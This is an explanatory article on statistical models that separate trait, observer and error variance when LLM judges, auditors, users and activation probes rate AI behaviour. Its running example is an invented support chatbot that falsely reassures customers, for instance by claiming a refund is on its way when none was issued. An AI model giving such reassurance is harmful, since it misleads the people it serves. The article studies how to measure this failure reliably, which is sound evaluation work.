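# Interchangeable and structurally different observers in latent-variable models of reports on AI behaviour

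## Reports on an AI system and the latent variables behind them

A latent-variable model is a statistical model that explains a set of observed scores by a quantity that nobody observes directly. Psychologists developed such models largely for tests and ratings of people. For example, when a mother, a father and a teacher fill in the same questionnaire about a child's attention problems, their answers agree only in part. Some of the disagreement is noise and some arises because each of them sees different parts of the child's behaviour, and a good model separates these two sources.

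People who study the behaviour of AI systems collect reports from several sources. Crowd workers, experts and other language models grade a language model's output, users say whether an answer helped them, and small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity. These reports disagree, and whether it makes sense to average them depends on why they disagree.

### The running example

Suppose a company has 1,000 transcripts of conversations between customers and its support assistant, a chatbot that runs on a language model. The company wants to know how much false reassurance the transcripts contain. False reassurance here means telling a customer that a problem is solved or harmless when it is not. For example, the assistant might say that a refund is on its way when nobody has issued one. Fadurudeen (2026), in *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, measured the same failure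 in a weather assistant, where it means telling a user that no alert or no hazard exists while an official alert is active.

Each transcript is a target, which is what the reports are about. An observer is any human or automated source of reports on a target. The company draws a few language model judges (models instructed to grade a transcript) from a large pool of similar judges. A named expert auditor reads every transcript, and the end user who had the conversation fills in a short form. The last observer is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations and outputs a score. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's activations hold and, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), have since adapted them into active safety monitors.

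All marks run from 0 to 10, where 10 means no false reassurance. Each observer gives at least two marks per transcript. The judges, the auditor and the user answer two questions, whether the assistant's claims about the case were true and whether the customer had good grounds to feel as calm as the assistant suggested. A probe cannot answer questions, so the company averages the probe's output once over the odd-numbered messages and once over the even-numbered ones.

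The company is invented, but researchers already combine several of these observers. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares a language model judge and human annotators with an expert auditor, who labelled 522 summaries of customer-support cases. The judge agreed with the auditor more closely than the annotators did on almost all metrics. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's replies to people in distress. Two language model judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters, including on whether a reply endorsed the user's own reading of events. Lay raters, by majority vote, identified only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters had found. Carelessness or a different idea of what counts as endorsement could explain this gap, and the percentage alone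 is not enough to tell which.

### One report as an equation

The usual starting point is one equation for a single mark:

Y = α + λT + E

Y is the mark. T is the latent variable, here the transcript's freedom from false reassurance, which the analyst infers from the pattern of several marks. The intercept α is the average mark the observer would give to a transcript with T = 0. The loading λ is how much the mark changes when T rises by one unit. E is random error, which covers influences on this particular mark that would not recur systematically, such as a human's lapse of attention or the randomness in sampling a language model's output.

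If the auditor has an intercept of 1 and a loading of 0.8 on a question, the expected mark for a transcript with T = 5 is 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5. If the auditor gives a 6, the error is +1. The expected mark is the auditor's true score on that transcript. "True" here means only that the observer's random error has been removed, so an observer who is consistently wrong still has a true score.

In *A longitudinal multilevel CFA-MTMM model for interchangeable and structurally different methods*, Koch, Schultze and colleagues (2014) build the equation in two steps. They first split every mark into a true score and an error. Then, if the true scores behind several marks are linear functions of one another, a single latent variable can replace them, and each mark needs only its own intercept and loading.

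Observers' intercepts can differ greatly. If two observers have equal loadings, the one with the lower intercept scores lower by a constant amount and is called more severe; the other is more lenient. In an audit of essay grading, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), the most lenient language model judge scored 30 points above the human raters on a scale from 0 to 1000, and the most severe scored 189 points below them. On a second set of essays, the judges' severities spread over 15 to 33% of the score range, whereas two trained human raters differed by at most 1%. These figures are for essays, and the differences may be larger or smaller for transcripts.

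*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) also uses loadings and intercepts, in a study of judges that choose between two candidate answers. When judge j sees comparison i in its original form, the log-odds that the judge prefers the first candidate equal a_j q_i + b_j + error. Here q_i is the preference that the panel of judges shares on that comparison, a_j is how strongly the judge responds to it, and b_j is the judge's own leaning towards the first candidate. The study fits this model without any labels of the truth, so q_i is whatever the judges have in common, right or wrong. T may likewise reflect errors that the observers share.

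To estimate any of these quantities, the analyst needs variation across transcripts. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of marks from their mean. Marks of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and distances of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so their variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 5. To compute the covariance of two sets of marks, one multiplies the two distances for each transcript and averages the products. If a second observer gives the same four transcripts 4, 4, 8 and 8, the distances are −2, −2, 2 and 2, and the covariance is (6 + 2 + 2 + 6) / 4 = 4. It is positive because transcripts that one observer marks high tend to get high marks from the other. Subtracting two points from each of the second observer's marks would change neither number. Severity therefore does not affect correlations, which are covariances rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.

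As long as error is unrelated to T, the variance of a mark splits cleanly:

Var(Y) = λ² Var(T) + Var(E)

If the loading is 0.8, the variance of T is 5 and the error variance is 0.8, the mark has a variance of 0.8² × 5 + 0.8 = 3.2 + 0.8 = 4. The mark's reliability is the share of this variance that does not come from error, which is 3.2 / 4 = 0.8.

### Why each observer gives two scores

Something is missing from the equation once several observers report on the same transcript. A customer whose refund did arrive, by luck, may see nothing wrong with a promise that the auditor knows to have been baseless. This is not severity, because it differs from transcript to transcript. Nor is it random error, because the customer would say the same if asked again. The part of an observer's true score that the trait does not account for is the observer factor, M:

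Y = α + λT + M + E

If each observer gives a transcript only one mark, we can estimate only the sum of M and E. If the auditor gives a transcript 5 and the user gives it 9, the extra four points may be the user's settled view or a slip, and we still can't tell which after going through all 1,000 transcripts. The table shows two imaginary sets of users. All loadings are 1, and T is the auditor's true score, which makes the auditor the reference observer.

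| | Users with a view of their own | Careless users |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of T | 4 | 4 |
| Variance of the users' observer factor M | 5 | 1 |
| Variance of random error E | 1 | 5 |
| Variance of one user mark | 10 | 10 |
| Covariance of a user mark with an auditor mark | 4 | 4 |
| Covariance of the user's two marks | 9 | 5 |

An analyst with one mark per user has only the variance of 10 and the covariance of 4, which are the same in both columns. A second mark per user adds the covariance between the two marks. Because their random errors are unrelated, this covariance equals the variance of T plus the variance of M, which is 9 for the first set of users and 5 for the second. Subtracting 4 from this covariance gives the variance of M, and subtracting it from 10 gives the variance of the random error.

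Collecting more marks from each careless user would average out most of the noise and bring the result close to the auditor's. Collecting more from each user in the other set would mainly give a more precise estimate of a view that differs from the auditor's. If the auditor's marks have a variance of 5, of which 1 is error, an auditor mark and a user mark correlate at 0.57 in both cases, but the true scores correlate at 0.89 for the careless users and 0.67 for the others.

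Geiser, Burns and Servera (2014), in *Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods*, recommend several scores per observer and trait, partly because researchers can then estimate measurement error more properly. The benefit depends on the scores measuring the same thing. They give the example of a depression questionnaire with one item on sadness and another on sleeping problems, whose true scores need not change together. Similarly, an assistant may be accurate at the start of a conversation and soothing at the end, which is a reason to split a transcript into odd and even messages rather than first and second halves. Errors must also be independent. If a judge gives both scores in one output, one misreading may affect both, and the latent-variable model will then count that error as part of M. Asking a judge the identical question twice at temperature 0,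 the setting that makes a language model's output nearly repeatable, doesn't solve this, because the second answer is little more than a copy of the first.

Fadurudeen's pilot illustrates the uncertainty in a single rater's labels. One person, who had also built the system, labelled all 342 answers that five versions of the assistant gave while an alert was active. A first yes-or-no pass over some of the answers found false reassurance in 6 of the production version's 66. Fadurudeen then wrote a scheme with seven categories and applied it to all the answers, and the production version's count fell to 0. Of the 25 answers flagged in the first pass, 22 lost the flag, while 4 others gained one. Because the rule changed between the passes, nobody can tell how many of these changes came from a better definition and how many from the rater's own inconsistency. The study's main contrast seems more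 reliable. With a neutral prompt, 26 of 69 answers were falsely reassuring when the model had no access to alerts, and none were when it had access. That difference is too large for ordinary slips to explain, though a second rater might still use a different threshold for false reassurance.

### From a matrix of correlations to the type of observer

The advice to collect two ratings dates back at least to a 1915 monograph by Webb, which *Structural Equation Modeling of Multiple Rater Data* (Eid, Geiser and Koch, 2025) quotes. Webb estimated reliability by correlating the ratings of two people. This procedure treats a lasting difference of view between the two raters as unreliability, which is the confusion in the table.

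Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a study design for separating a trait from the method used to measure it. They regarded every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the two. A researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods, then put all the correlations among the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well, and more highly than scores for different traits from the same method.

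That second requirement often failed. One data set that Campbell and Fiske reprint has peer ratings of intelligence and effort for 166 people. The two ratings correlated at 0.66, but peer-rated intelligence correlated at only 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, and at the same 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. The peers had apparently formed a general impression of each person, which influenced both ratings. The same could happen with a judge that marks transcripts for false reassurance and politeness together. In the typical study that Campbell and Fiske found, the method contributed more variance than the trait.

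They were willing to count each rater as a separate method, and psychometricians still usually call an observer a "method" or a "rater". They also placed reliability and validity on one continuum, where reliability is agreement between maximally similar methods and validity is agreement between maximally different ones. By that standard, agreement between two judges from one pool is near the reliability end, and agreement between a judge and the auditor is further towards validity.

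The matrix could not remove random error and had no formal significance tests, which Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) name among its main limits in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. Confirmatory factor analysis addressed both limits. The researcher specifies in advance which latent variables affect which scores, then checks how well the variances and covariances this specification implies match the data. In the version closest to the 1959 design, every trait and every method has its own factor, like T and M in the equation above. Maul (2013), in *Method Effects and the Meaning of Measurement*, objects to the name "method factor" because such a factor varies over the persons rated and not over the methods. If the auditor's marks had an observer factor, it would thus have 1,000 values, one for each transcript.

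In practice, estimation of these models repeatedly failed to converge or produced negative variances, which are impossible. Herbert Marsh and colleagues note that this happened even with data simulated to fit the model. In an earlier review, Marsh found that ill-defined solutions were frequent in three separate studies. Alternative versions of the models tended to hide the problem rather than solve it, and some of the supposed method factors appeared to contain trait variance.

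Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, wrote that the search for a model that fits had often been data-driven and highly arbitrary. They argued that researchers should instead choose the model based on the type of observer in the study, which an analyst can determine before seeing any data. Marsh and colleagues, however, still find no consensus among experts on the best model, and they add that researchers underuse designs with several scores per observer.

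Interchangeable observers, such as students who rate a professor's teaching, are drawn at random from one pool, and any of them could replace another without changing the model. Structurally different observers, such as a person's parent and sibling, are included because of their role or their access to the target, and they cannot replace one another. Both examples come from *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015).

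## Deciding whether an observer is a random draw or a fixed source

To tell the two kinds of observer apart, an analyst can write down how each observer gets into the data.

### One round of sampling or two

Koch and colleagues describe two rounds of sampling for interchangeable observers. The researcher first draws a target, such as a teacher, from all possible targets, and then draws a few of that target's possible raters, such as students in the teacher's classes. With structurally different observers, sampling stops after the first round. Geiser and colleagues point out that once a researcher has sampled professors, that sample determines who provides the self-ratings and which department heads provide reports. The researcher can still draw students at random to rate the same professors, so one study may contain both kinds of observer.

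The support company draws transcripts, and for each transcript it draws three judges from its pool. The end user comes with the conversation, and the auditor and the probe are the same for every transcript. The numbering of the judges is arbitrary, so there is no reason to give judge 1 a different intercept or loading from judge 2. The user, the auditor and the probe each need their own intercept and loading.

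### Four questions

The analyst can put these questions to each observer, in this order:

1. Could another draw from the same pool have put a different observer in this one's place? If not, the observer is fixed.
2. Would the replacement have seen the same information about the target? If not, the observer is fixed.
3. Does the conclusion concern these particular observers or all observers like them? If only these, the analyst should treat them as fixed, even if they came from a random draw.
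4. Do the same observers score every target (a crossed design), or does each target have its own (a nested design)? The answer doesn't change the kind of observer, but it changes the equation.

Replacement presupposes a pool that somebody can describe. For crowd workers this might be everyone on a platform who passed a qualifying test. "Language model judges" is much vaguer, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how much depends on the definition. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt. Adding questions averages out the peculiarities of single questions, but a judge's lasting tendency to favour particular systems remains. With one judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed

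σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge))

where the first term is the variance between systems and the other is the variance of the judges' disagreements about particular systems. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots, this ceiling was 0.60 for the pool of nine. It rose to 0.80 when Anand removed a deliberately weak judge, an outdated model and a duplicate of one judge served through another provider. Anand concludes that a reliability figure without a stated pool is undetermined.

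The question about information matters because observers with the same job title may see different things. Koch and colleagues count a person's peers as interchangeable because they have more or less the same access to that person's behaviour. Geiser and colleagues note that peers' access can differ, since a participant who has to bring two randomly selected friends to the laboratory may bring a best friend and a distant acquaintance. Likewise, if the company gives some of its judges the refund database and others only the transcript, it has two pools of judges.

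A study's purpose determines whether its conclusions should extend beyond its observers. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, advise medical researchers to decide this before collecting data. If the two physicians in a study are the only ones who read scans in that hospital, the analyst can estimate the difference between them and calculate a confidence interval for it. If they represent physicians in general, the analyst needs the variance among physicians, which takes more data to estimate well because two physicians provide very little information about it.

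### Nested and crossed designs

Meiser and Steinwascher (2014), in *Different kinds of interchangeable methods in multitrait-multimethod analysis*, point out that even interchangeable raters come in two arrangements. If each rater scores only one target, the mark that rater r gives to target t is

Y(t,r) = S(t) + U(t,r) + E(t,r)

S(t) is the average true score of target t over all the raters who might have scored it, and U(t,r) is rater r's lasting departure from that average. The departures on different targets are independent because they come from different raters. As before, the analyst needs at least two marks from each rater to separate U from random error.

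Students who take courses with several teachers break this independence, since a severe student is severe with all of them. Meiser and Steinwascher then use

Y(t,r) = S(t) + R(r) + E(t,r)

where R(r) stays with the rater from target to target. This effect recurs, so even single marks are enough to estimate it. Anything peculiar to one rater on one target remains mixed with the error unless the rater gives several marks.

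Suppose each of the company's 1,000 transcripts gets marks from five crowd workers, and severity has a variance of 1 across workers. In a nested design, with 5,000 different workers, severity adds 1/5,000 to the variance of the overall average, a standard error of about 0.014 points. In a crossed design, where the same five workers mark everything, it adds 1/5, a standard error of about 0.45. An analyst who mistook the crossed design for a nested one would understate the standard error from severity by a factor of more than 30. The crossed design is better for comparing two transcripts, because the same five severities affect both averages and cancel.

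The error may affect other results less. Meiser and Steinwascher cite early simulations in which multi-rater models that ignored crossing estimated the variance components roughly correctly but could understate the standard errors. *A Cross-Classified CFA-MTMM Model for Structurally Different and Nonindependent Interchangeable Methods* (2016) covers the case where such overlapping raters appear alongside fixed observers.

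### The classification

The table takes one transcript as the target unless it mentions another.

| Observer | Kind | Crossed or nested | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls of one model with one prompt | Repeated marks from a single observer | Nested: new calls for each transcript | A cache that returns the stored answer makes the extra calls worthless |
| Paraphrased judge prompts | Interchangeable wordings of one judge | Crossed if all transcripts get the same wordings | A changed rubric or answer format makes a different, fixed judge |
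| Successive versions of one model | Fixed | Crossed if every version scores everything | If each version scores only its own months, nobody can separate version from date |
| Judges from different vendors | Fixed, if the company chose them by name | Usually crossed | A random draw from a stated list makes them interchangeable |
| Crowd workers | Interchangeable | Usually partly crossed, since a worker marks several transcripts | Giving medical cases only to nurses creates a separate pool |
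| Named auditor | Fixed | Crossed | Nothing, as long as the conclusion is about this auditor |
| Auditor drawn from a roster | Interchangeable | Nested or partly crossed, with a new draw for each transcript | One draw for the whole study leaves a single auditor, in effect fixed |
| End users | Fixed by the session | One per transcript | If the target is a whole version of the assistant, users become random draws |
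| The model's self-report | Fixed | Crossed if one model produced all the transcripts | A fresh copy that sees only the transcript is just another judge |
| Probe | Fixed | Crossed | Many probes trained by one recipe from different random starts form a pool |

A random draw is not enough by itself. If the company draws one auditor from a roster of 30 and gives her all 1,000 transcripts, the analyst can't tell how much the other 29 would have differed from her. The probe is fixed partly because it is the only observer in the table that reads activations.

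### What counts as one judge

The boundaries of an LLM judge are less obvious than those of a human observer. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a combination of six components: the model checkpoint, chat template, rubric, decoder, parser and serving software, so changing any of them creates a new judge. The paper describes the judges in its main experiment as named configurations, not samples from a population.

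This definition is useful for record-keeping but too strict for deciding how many observers a panel contains. Anand's duplicate judge had the same weights as another judge but was reached by a different route, so the definition counts it as a new observer. The variation from the route was only 1.4 to 5.0% of the disagreement among different current models, so a company that reaches one model through five providers has barely more than one observer.

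Paraphrases are harder to classify. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge's stability with typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a full rewrite of the sentences, or a new order of rubric items, as a new measurement instrument. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) is more permissive. It treats prompt variants as random draws if they measure the same thing, which requires the rubric, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring mode to stay constant. Messing's conditions seem to suit the support company better, because its staff would naturally rewrite whole sentences while keeping the rubric. However, changing "claims that are false" to "claims that might mislead" changes the rubric,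 even if the prompts look similar.

Successive versions of a model fail the replacement question, because they form a sequence and the company cannot draw next year's version today. They also make it easy to lose track of exactly which judge was used. In Anand's audit of papers that use language model judges to compare systems, about 91% named the judge model but only 39% gave a specific version. The 39% figure is uncertain, because a human coder with a looser standard counted 73% in a subsample.

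Judges from different vendors may not be a random sample, although they look most like one and researchers often combine them for variety. Anand describes the six current judges as two vendors' models at three levels of capability, not independent draws. In a separate test with five open-weight judges, disagreement was 2.17 times as large across model families as within them, after an adjustment for how much of the scale each judge used. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) studied judges from four open-weight families that chose between pairs of answers. Each family favoured its own answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and the composition of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a panel balanced by family. A company that wants a pool should therefore list the candidate models by family and draw within each family. It can then check whether the judges'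 intercepts and loadings are equal.

### One judge, two purposes

Researchers who study automated scoring have made both choices, and each is right for its purpose. Messing treats judge models as fixed because people usually select them deliberately and have no wider population of models in mind. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats raters as random because it aims to generalise beyond the raters it used. The judges are fixed if the company will use the same three every month and wants to know whether the assistant is improving. If it wants to publish a figure that another firm could reproduce with other judges from the same pool, they are random draws.

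A wrong choice in either direction causes problems. Messing's confidence intervals allow for new judges, and they were too wide in simulations that concerned only a fixed panel, where they contained the true value 99 to 100% of the time instead of the intended 95%. *GIM* (2026), which tests models on tasks that combine several cognitive skills, illustrates the opposite risk. Its five judges differed in leniency by up to 1.10 logits (units of log-odds), about a third of the range of ability among the models tested. Once the analysts had estimated and subtracted each judge's leniency, any of the five could place a model on the same scale. *GIM* calls these judges "interchangeable", but not in the sense used here, because they are fixed observers with known corrections and there would be no correction for a sixth judge.

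### Many users, one fixed role

End users are a fixed source, though they are easy to mistake for a large random sample of observers because the company's 1,000 transcripts come from up to 1,000 customers. No other customer could have reported on a given session in the user's place, because nobody else knows what the user already knew or whether the refund arrived. Psychologists treat "mother" as one fixed source for the same reason, even though a study of 1,000 children has 1,000 mothers. The model gives the user's role one intercept and one loading, and the observer factor includes whatever is peculiar to a particular user in a particular session.

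Whether an observer is a random draw or a fixed source depends on the target. Suppose the company compares 20 versions of its assistant, each with thousands of users, and draws 50 users per version. It has sampled in two stages, like the researcher who drew students for each teacher, and the users are interchangeable. If some users tried several versions, the design is partly crossed.

### What rescoring with one judge measures

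Zhu (2026) argues in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that agreement between runs of a judge with the same prompt measures only the randomness in sampling the model's output. The wording of the instruction is constant, so the data contain no variation from wording. In a pilot, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave each the same score both times, for a reliability of 1.000, but a bad judge that repeats itself would get the same result.

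The three ways in Zhu's title are three statistics computed from a single run. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 210 short answers to science questions, written for the study so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist elements was known. For 180 of them, the output contained ten readable verdicts. KR-20, a measure of how consistently the elements rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for the answer key. If 0.52 were the judge's reliability, it would also be the reliability of the key, which makes no mistakes. The other two statistics, which resemble the accuracy of a pass-or-fail decision, were only 0.54 to 0.68 and 0.75 to 0.85 for the key, depending on the pass mark. These results are measured, but Zhu also ran a simulation at the judge's actual error rate of 4.72%, in which changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

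To measure the missing variation, Zhu proposes scoring 210 responses with each of three paraphrases of the instruction while keeping the checklist the same. An analysis of variance would then separate the variance in marks due to responses, wording and the remainder. Zhu has not run this design on a real judge, and the results come from 200 simulated studies in each of four scenarios. In the scenario where the judge always gives a response the same mark under a given wording, the estimates of wording variance averaged 0.177, close to the true value of 0.175, but their standard deviation was 0.183. Because three wordings leave only two degrees of freedom, the design would be more reliable for detecting variation from wording than for estimating its size.

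Measurements on real judges support the central argument. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model judge 40 pairs of answers, using 48 prompt wordings, both answer orders and four calls for each combination. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the chance that two calls with the same wording and order disagreed fell from 35% to 0.6%. The part of the disagreement that came from wording rose almost fivefold, from 0.011 to 0.054 on the same scale. Rescoring at temperature 0 would therefore have made the judge look nearly perfect even though it had become more dependent on wording.

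Wording may still matter much less than the choice of model. With three judges and 141 responses from a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score to differences between judges, 12.4% to wordings that affected the judges differently, and under 0.5% to wording alone. If the support company wants its figure to hold for other judges in the pool, paraphrasing one judge's prompt would leave out differences between judges, which were the largest source of variation in Messing's data.

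## The model for observers drawn at random from one pool

Suppose the support company draws three judges from its pool for every transcript, and each judge answers both questions. A mark then depends on the question, the transcript and the judge that happened to come up. With i for the question, t for the transcript and r for the judge, the model is

Y_itr = α_i + λ_i T_t + γ_i M_tr + E_itr

As before, T, M and E are the trait, the observer factor and random error. The loading γ_i is how strongly judge r's observer factor on transcript t affects the answer to question i. The latent variables have no natural scale, so the analyst picks one question and sets its intercept to 0 and both its loadings to 1. The data determine all the other loadings if there are three or more questions, but with only two, as here, the analyst usually sets the second question's γ to 1 as well.

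### Why the judges have no parameters of their own

The intercepts and loadings have an index for the question because judges may, for example, give lower marks for whether the customer had good grounds for calm than for whether the claims were true. The intercepts and loadings have no index for the judge because "judge 1" and "judge 2" only record the order of the draws. If the first draw had a higher intercept than the second in the population, the order would carry information about the judges, and the draws would not be random. In a sample, the first draws may still average slightly higher than the second by chance. In their 2014 paper on invariance, Geiser and colleagues add that random draws imply equal error variances and equal variances of the observer factors.

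Koch and colleagues define M as one rater's deviation from the expected true score of all the raters a target could have had, and its other properties follow from this definition. If a pool of four judges has true scores of 3, 5, 6 and 10 on a transcript, the average is 6 and the values of M are −3, −1, 0 and 4, which sum to zero. The deviations sum to zero for every transcript, whether its average is high or low, so M has a mean of zero and no correlation with T.

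The factors of two judges are uncorrelated because the draws are independent. This requires drawing with replacement or from a large pool. If the company drew two different judges from the pool of four, a first draw of 4 would leave only −3, −1 and 0 for the second, and the two factors would have a correlation of −1/3. With 40 judges the correlation is about −0.03, which is small enough to ignore.

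T is the average score that the whole pool would give, at least on the question that sets the scale, rather than the average of the three judges drawn. If the draws are 3, 5 and 6, their average is 4.67, although T is 6. T may also differ from the truth, because an error that every judge in the pool makes is part of the pool's average. Geiser and colleagues contrast this model with one in which the trait is the average true score of the observers actually used. In that model the observer factors must sum to zero within the panel, so with two observers one factor is the negative of the other.

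Koch and colleagues also assume that the observer factors all come from the same distribution, but this assumption can fail even when the draws are random. Suppose some judges in the pool use only the middle of the scale and others use all of it. The first group scores above the pool's average on very bad transcripts and below it on very good ones. M still averages zero, but its variance is larger at the extremes than in the middle. A single observer variance then understates the disagreement on the worst transcripts, which the company probably cares about most.

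### Two layouts of the same data

An analyst can fit this model in two ways. In the single-level version, each transcript is one row, with six columns for the three judges' answers to two questions. The model has one T and three observer factors, and the analyst constrains the intercepts and loadings to be equal across judges. In the two-level version, each judge's report is a row with two columns, and the 3,000 rows are grouped by transcript into 1,000 groups. T varies between groups, and M and E vary within them.

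Geiser, Bishop and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing latent state-trait and multiple-indicator latent growth curve models*, worked out this model for people who report their mood many times, with occasions in place of observers. They point out that models for interchangeable raters have the same structure.

Counting shows how the versions are related. Six columns have 6 means and 21 variances and covariances, or 27 numbers in total. If the judges are fully interchangeable, only 8 of these can differ:

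- the mean and variance of each question (4)
- the covariance between the two questions when one judge answers both (1)
- the covariances between the marks of two different judges, for the first question, for the second, and for one question with the other (3)

The two-level version estimates only these 8 numbers and leaves out the other 19. The single-level version includes them and can test whether they match. As Geiser and colleagues note, the two-level version therefore tends to appear to fit better, and adding raters doesn't make its test of fit stricter.

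The two-level version is convenient when there are many observers or when their number varies. In the mood study, 158 adolescents reported between 7 and 56 times each, and a single-level model would have needed 56 separate factors. The two-level version would suit the company if some transcripts got three judges and others eight. The single-level version is better with a few observers per target, provided the order of the columns means something. The test is informative if, for example, the first column always holds the judge that answered fastest. If the company shuffles the judges on each transcript, the columns are alike by construction and the test can fail only by chance.

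Equality constraints also make estimation more stable. In their 2015 simulations, Geiser and colleagues generated data from three interchangeable observers with three marks each. The constrained model, with 15 parameters, failed to converge in 3 of 54,000 runs, while a version with free loadings and 27 parameters failed in 1,945.

### How much one report is worth

Let all loadings be 1, and let the variance be 0.5 for the trait T, 0.3 for the observer factor M and 0.2 for random error. The total is 1, so T accounts for 0.50 of the variance of one report. This share is the intraclass correlation, and it equals the correlation between two observers' reports on the same transcript. *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* defines it for a simpler model, in which a report is the sum of a grand mean, a target effect and error, and each target has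 its own random set of observers. That model has no separate term for M, so M becomes part of the error.

The same report has a reliability of 0.8 as a measure of that judge's own settled view, because then only E counts as error. Its reliability as a measure of the pool's average is 0.50. The company wants the second figure if it is using the judges only to estimate what the pool would say.

The mean of n judges equals T plus the average of n observer factors plus the average of n errors. These are independent, so averaging divides their variances by n:

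Reliability of the mean = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3/n + 0.2/n)

For three judges this is 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, and for five it is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. If one report has reliability ρ, the general formula for n judges is nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Zhu applies this formula to checklist elements instead of judges.

More marks from the same judge reduce only the error variance. The table assumes that a judge's errors are independent from mark to mark.

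| Judges per transcript | One mark each | Two marks each | Unlimited marks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Three judges with one mark each do better than one judge with unlimited marks, who can reach at most 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Koch and colleagues interpret this ratio as a true intraclass correlation, the agreement between raters after removing random error. The company still needs two marks per judge to estimate M and E separately, but after that it should spend its budget on more judges.

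Repeated calls of one judge can therefore make the marks look more reliable than they are. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. The intraclass correlation was 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance was noise between repeated scores of the same answer. The paper attributes the remaining 55.3% to differences in quality, but this overstates the share due to quality, because a judge's consistent misjudgement of an answer also recurs in all 50 trials. The 0.77 corresponds to the 0.8 in the example, and the scores could be far less reliable as a measure of a pool's average.

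Reliability also depends on the transcripts. If the company selected transcripts with half the trait variance, 0.25, the same judges would have a reliability of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33. For this reason, Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' rule that any model with a reliability below 0.7 is unfit to judge. The standard error is more stable. The mean of three judges typically differs from the pool's average by √(0.5/3) = 0.41 points in both sets, so the company should report this figure next to the reliability.

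The trait variance is hard to estimate when there are few targets. Anand points out that a benchmark may have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom for its error variance, but only n − 1 for the variance between n systems. This hardly matters with 1,000 transcripts, but if the company compared 20 versions of its assistant, the reliability estimate would be quite uncertain no matter how many judges it used.

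### Why "judge 3 is biased" has no meaning here

The third column of marks holds the third draw for each transcript, which may be one judge on the first transcript and a different one on the next. The model has no parameter for a bias in "judge 3", because all three columns have the same expected mean. If the marks in the third column average 0.4 points less than the others, the gap is either chance or a sign that the draws were not random.

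The model still lets us say that the third report on a particular transcript lies two points above the pool's average, which is a value of M, or that judges in the pool differ with a standard deviation of √0.3 = 0.55. But when each judge scores only one transcript, a low M may reflect either the judge's general severity or an unusual view of that transcript. If a panel of named judges scores everything, the model needs a separate term for severity, such as the rater effect that Meiser and Steinwascher use for crossed designs.

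An analyst who has the judges' names can check whether the simpler model is adequate. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the correlation with three formulas: the one-way formula used above, one for absolute agreement, and one for consistency. The agreement formula counts constant differences between judges as error, and the consistency formula ignores them. If the three results are nearly equal, the one-way figure is fine. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, some judges are systematically more severe than others and the one-way figure is misleading.

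The claim that the pool is biased also has no meaning in this model, because T is the pool's own average. To make that claim, the company would need an observer from outside the pool, such as the auditor.

### Yes-or-no verdicts from one judge

Many judges give a verdict instead of a mark. The company might ask one judge ten times whether a transcript contains false reassurance and count the yeses. The calls now form the random sample, and the judge stays the same. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, developed a latent class model for such counts. In a latent class model, the latent variable is a category rather than a quantity. Here the category D is 1 if the transcript contains false reassurance and 0 if it doesn't.

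The model has three basic parameters. The prevalence θ is the share of transcripts with D = 1. The false acceptance rate ε₀ is the chance of a yes when D = 0, and the false rejection rate ε₁ is the chance of a no when D = 1. In the standard version, the number of yeses k in N calls follows a mixture of two binomial distributions:

k ~ (1 − θ) Bin(N, ε₀) + θ Bin(N, 1 − ε₁)

This model has no observer factor, so it assumes that the verdicts on a transcript are independent once D is known. But a judge that mistakes a polite apology for false reassurance will probably do so in most of the ten calls.

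Zhang and Martinez therefore give each transcript its own probability of a yes. It comes from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution for numbers between 0 and 1, whose mean is ε₀ or 1 − ε₁ depending on D. This gives the beta-binomial version:

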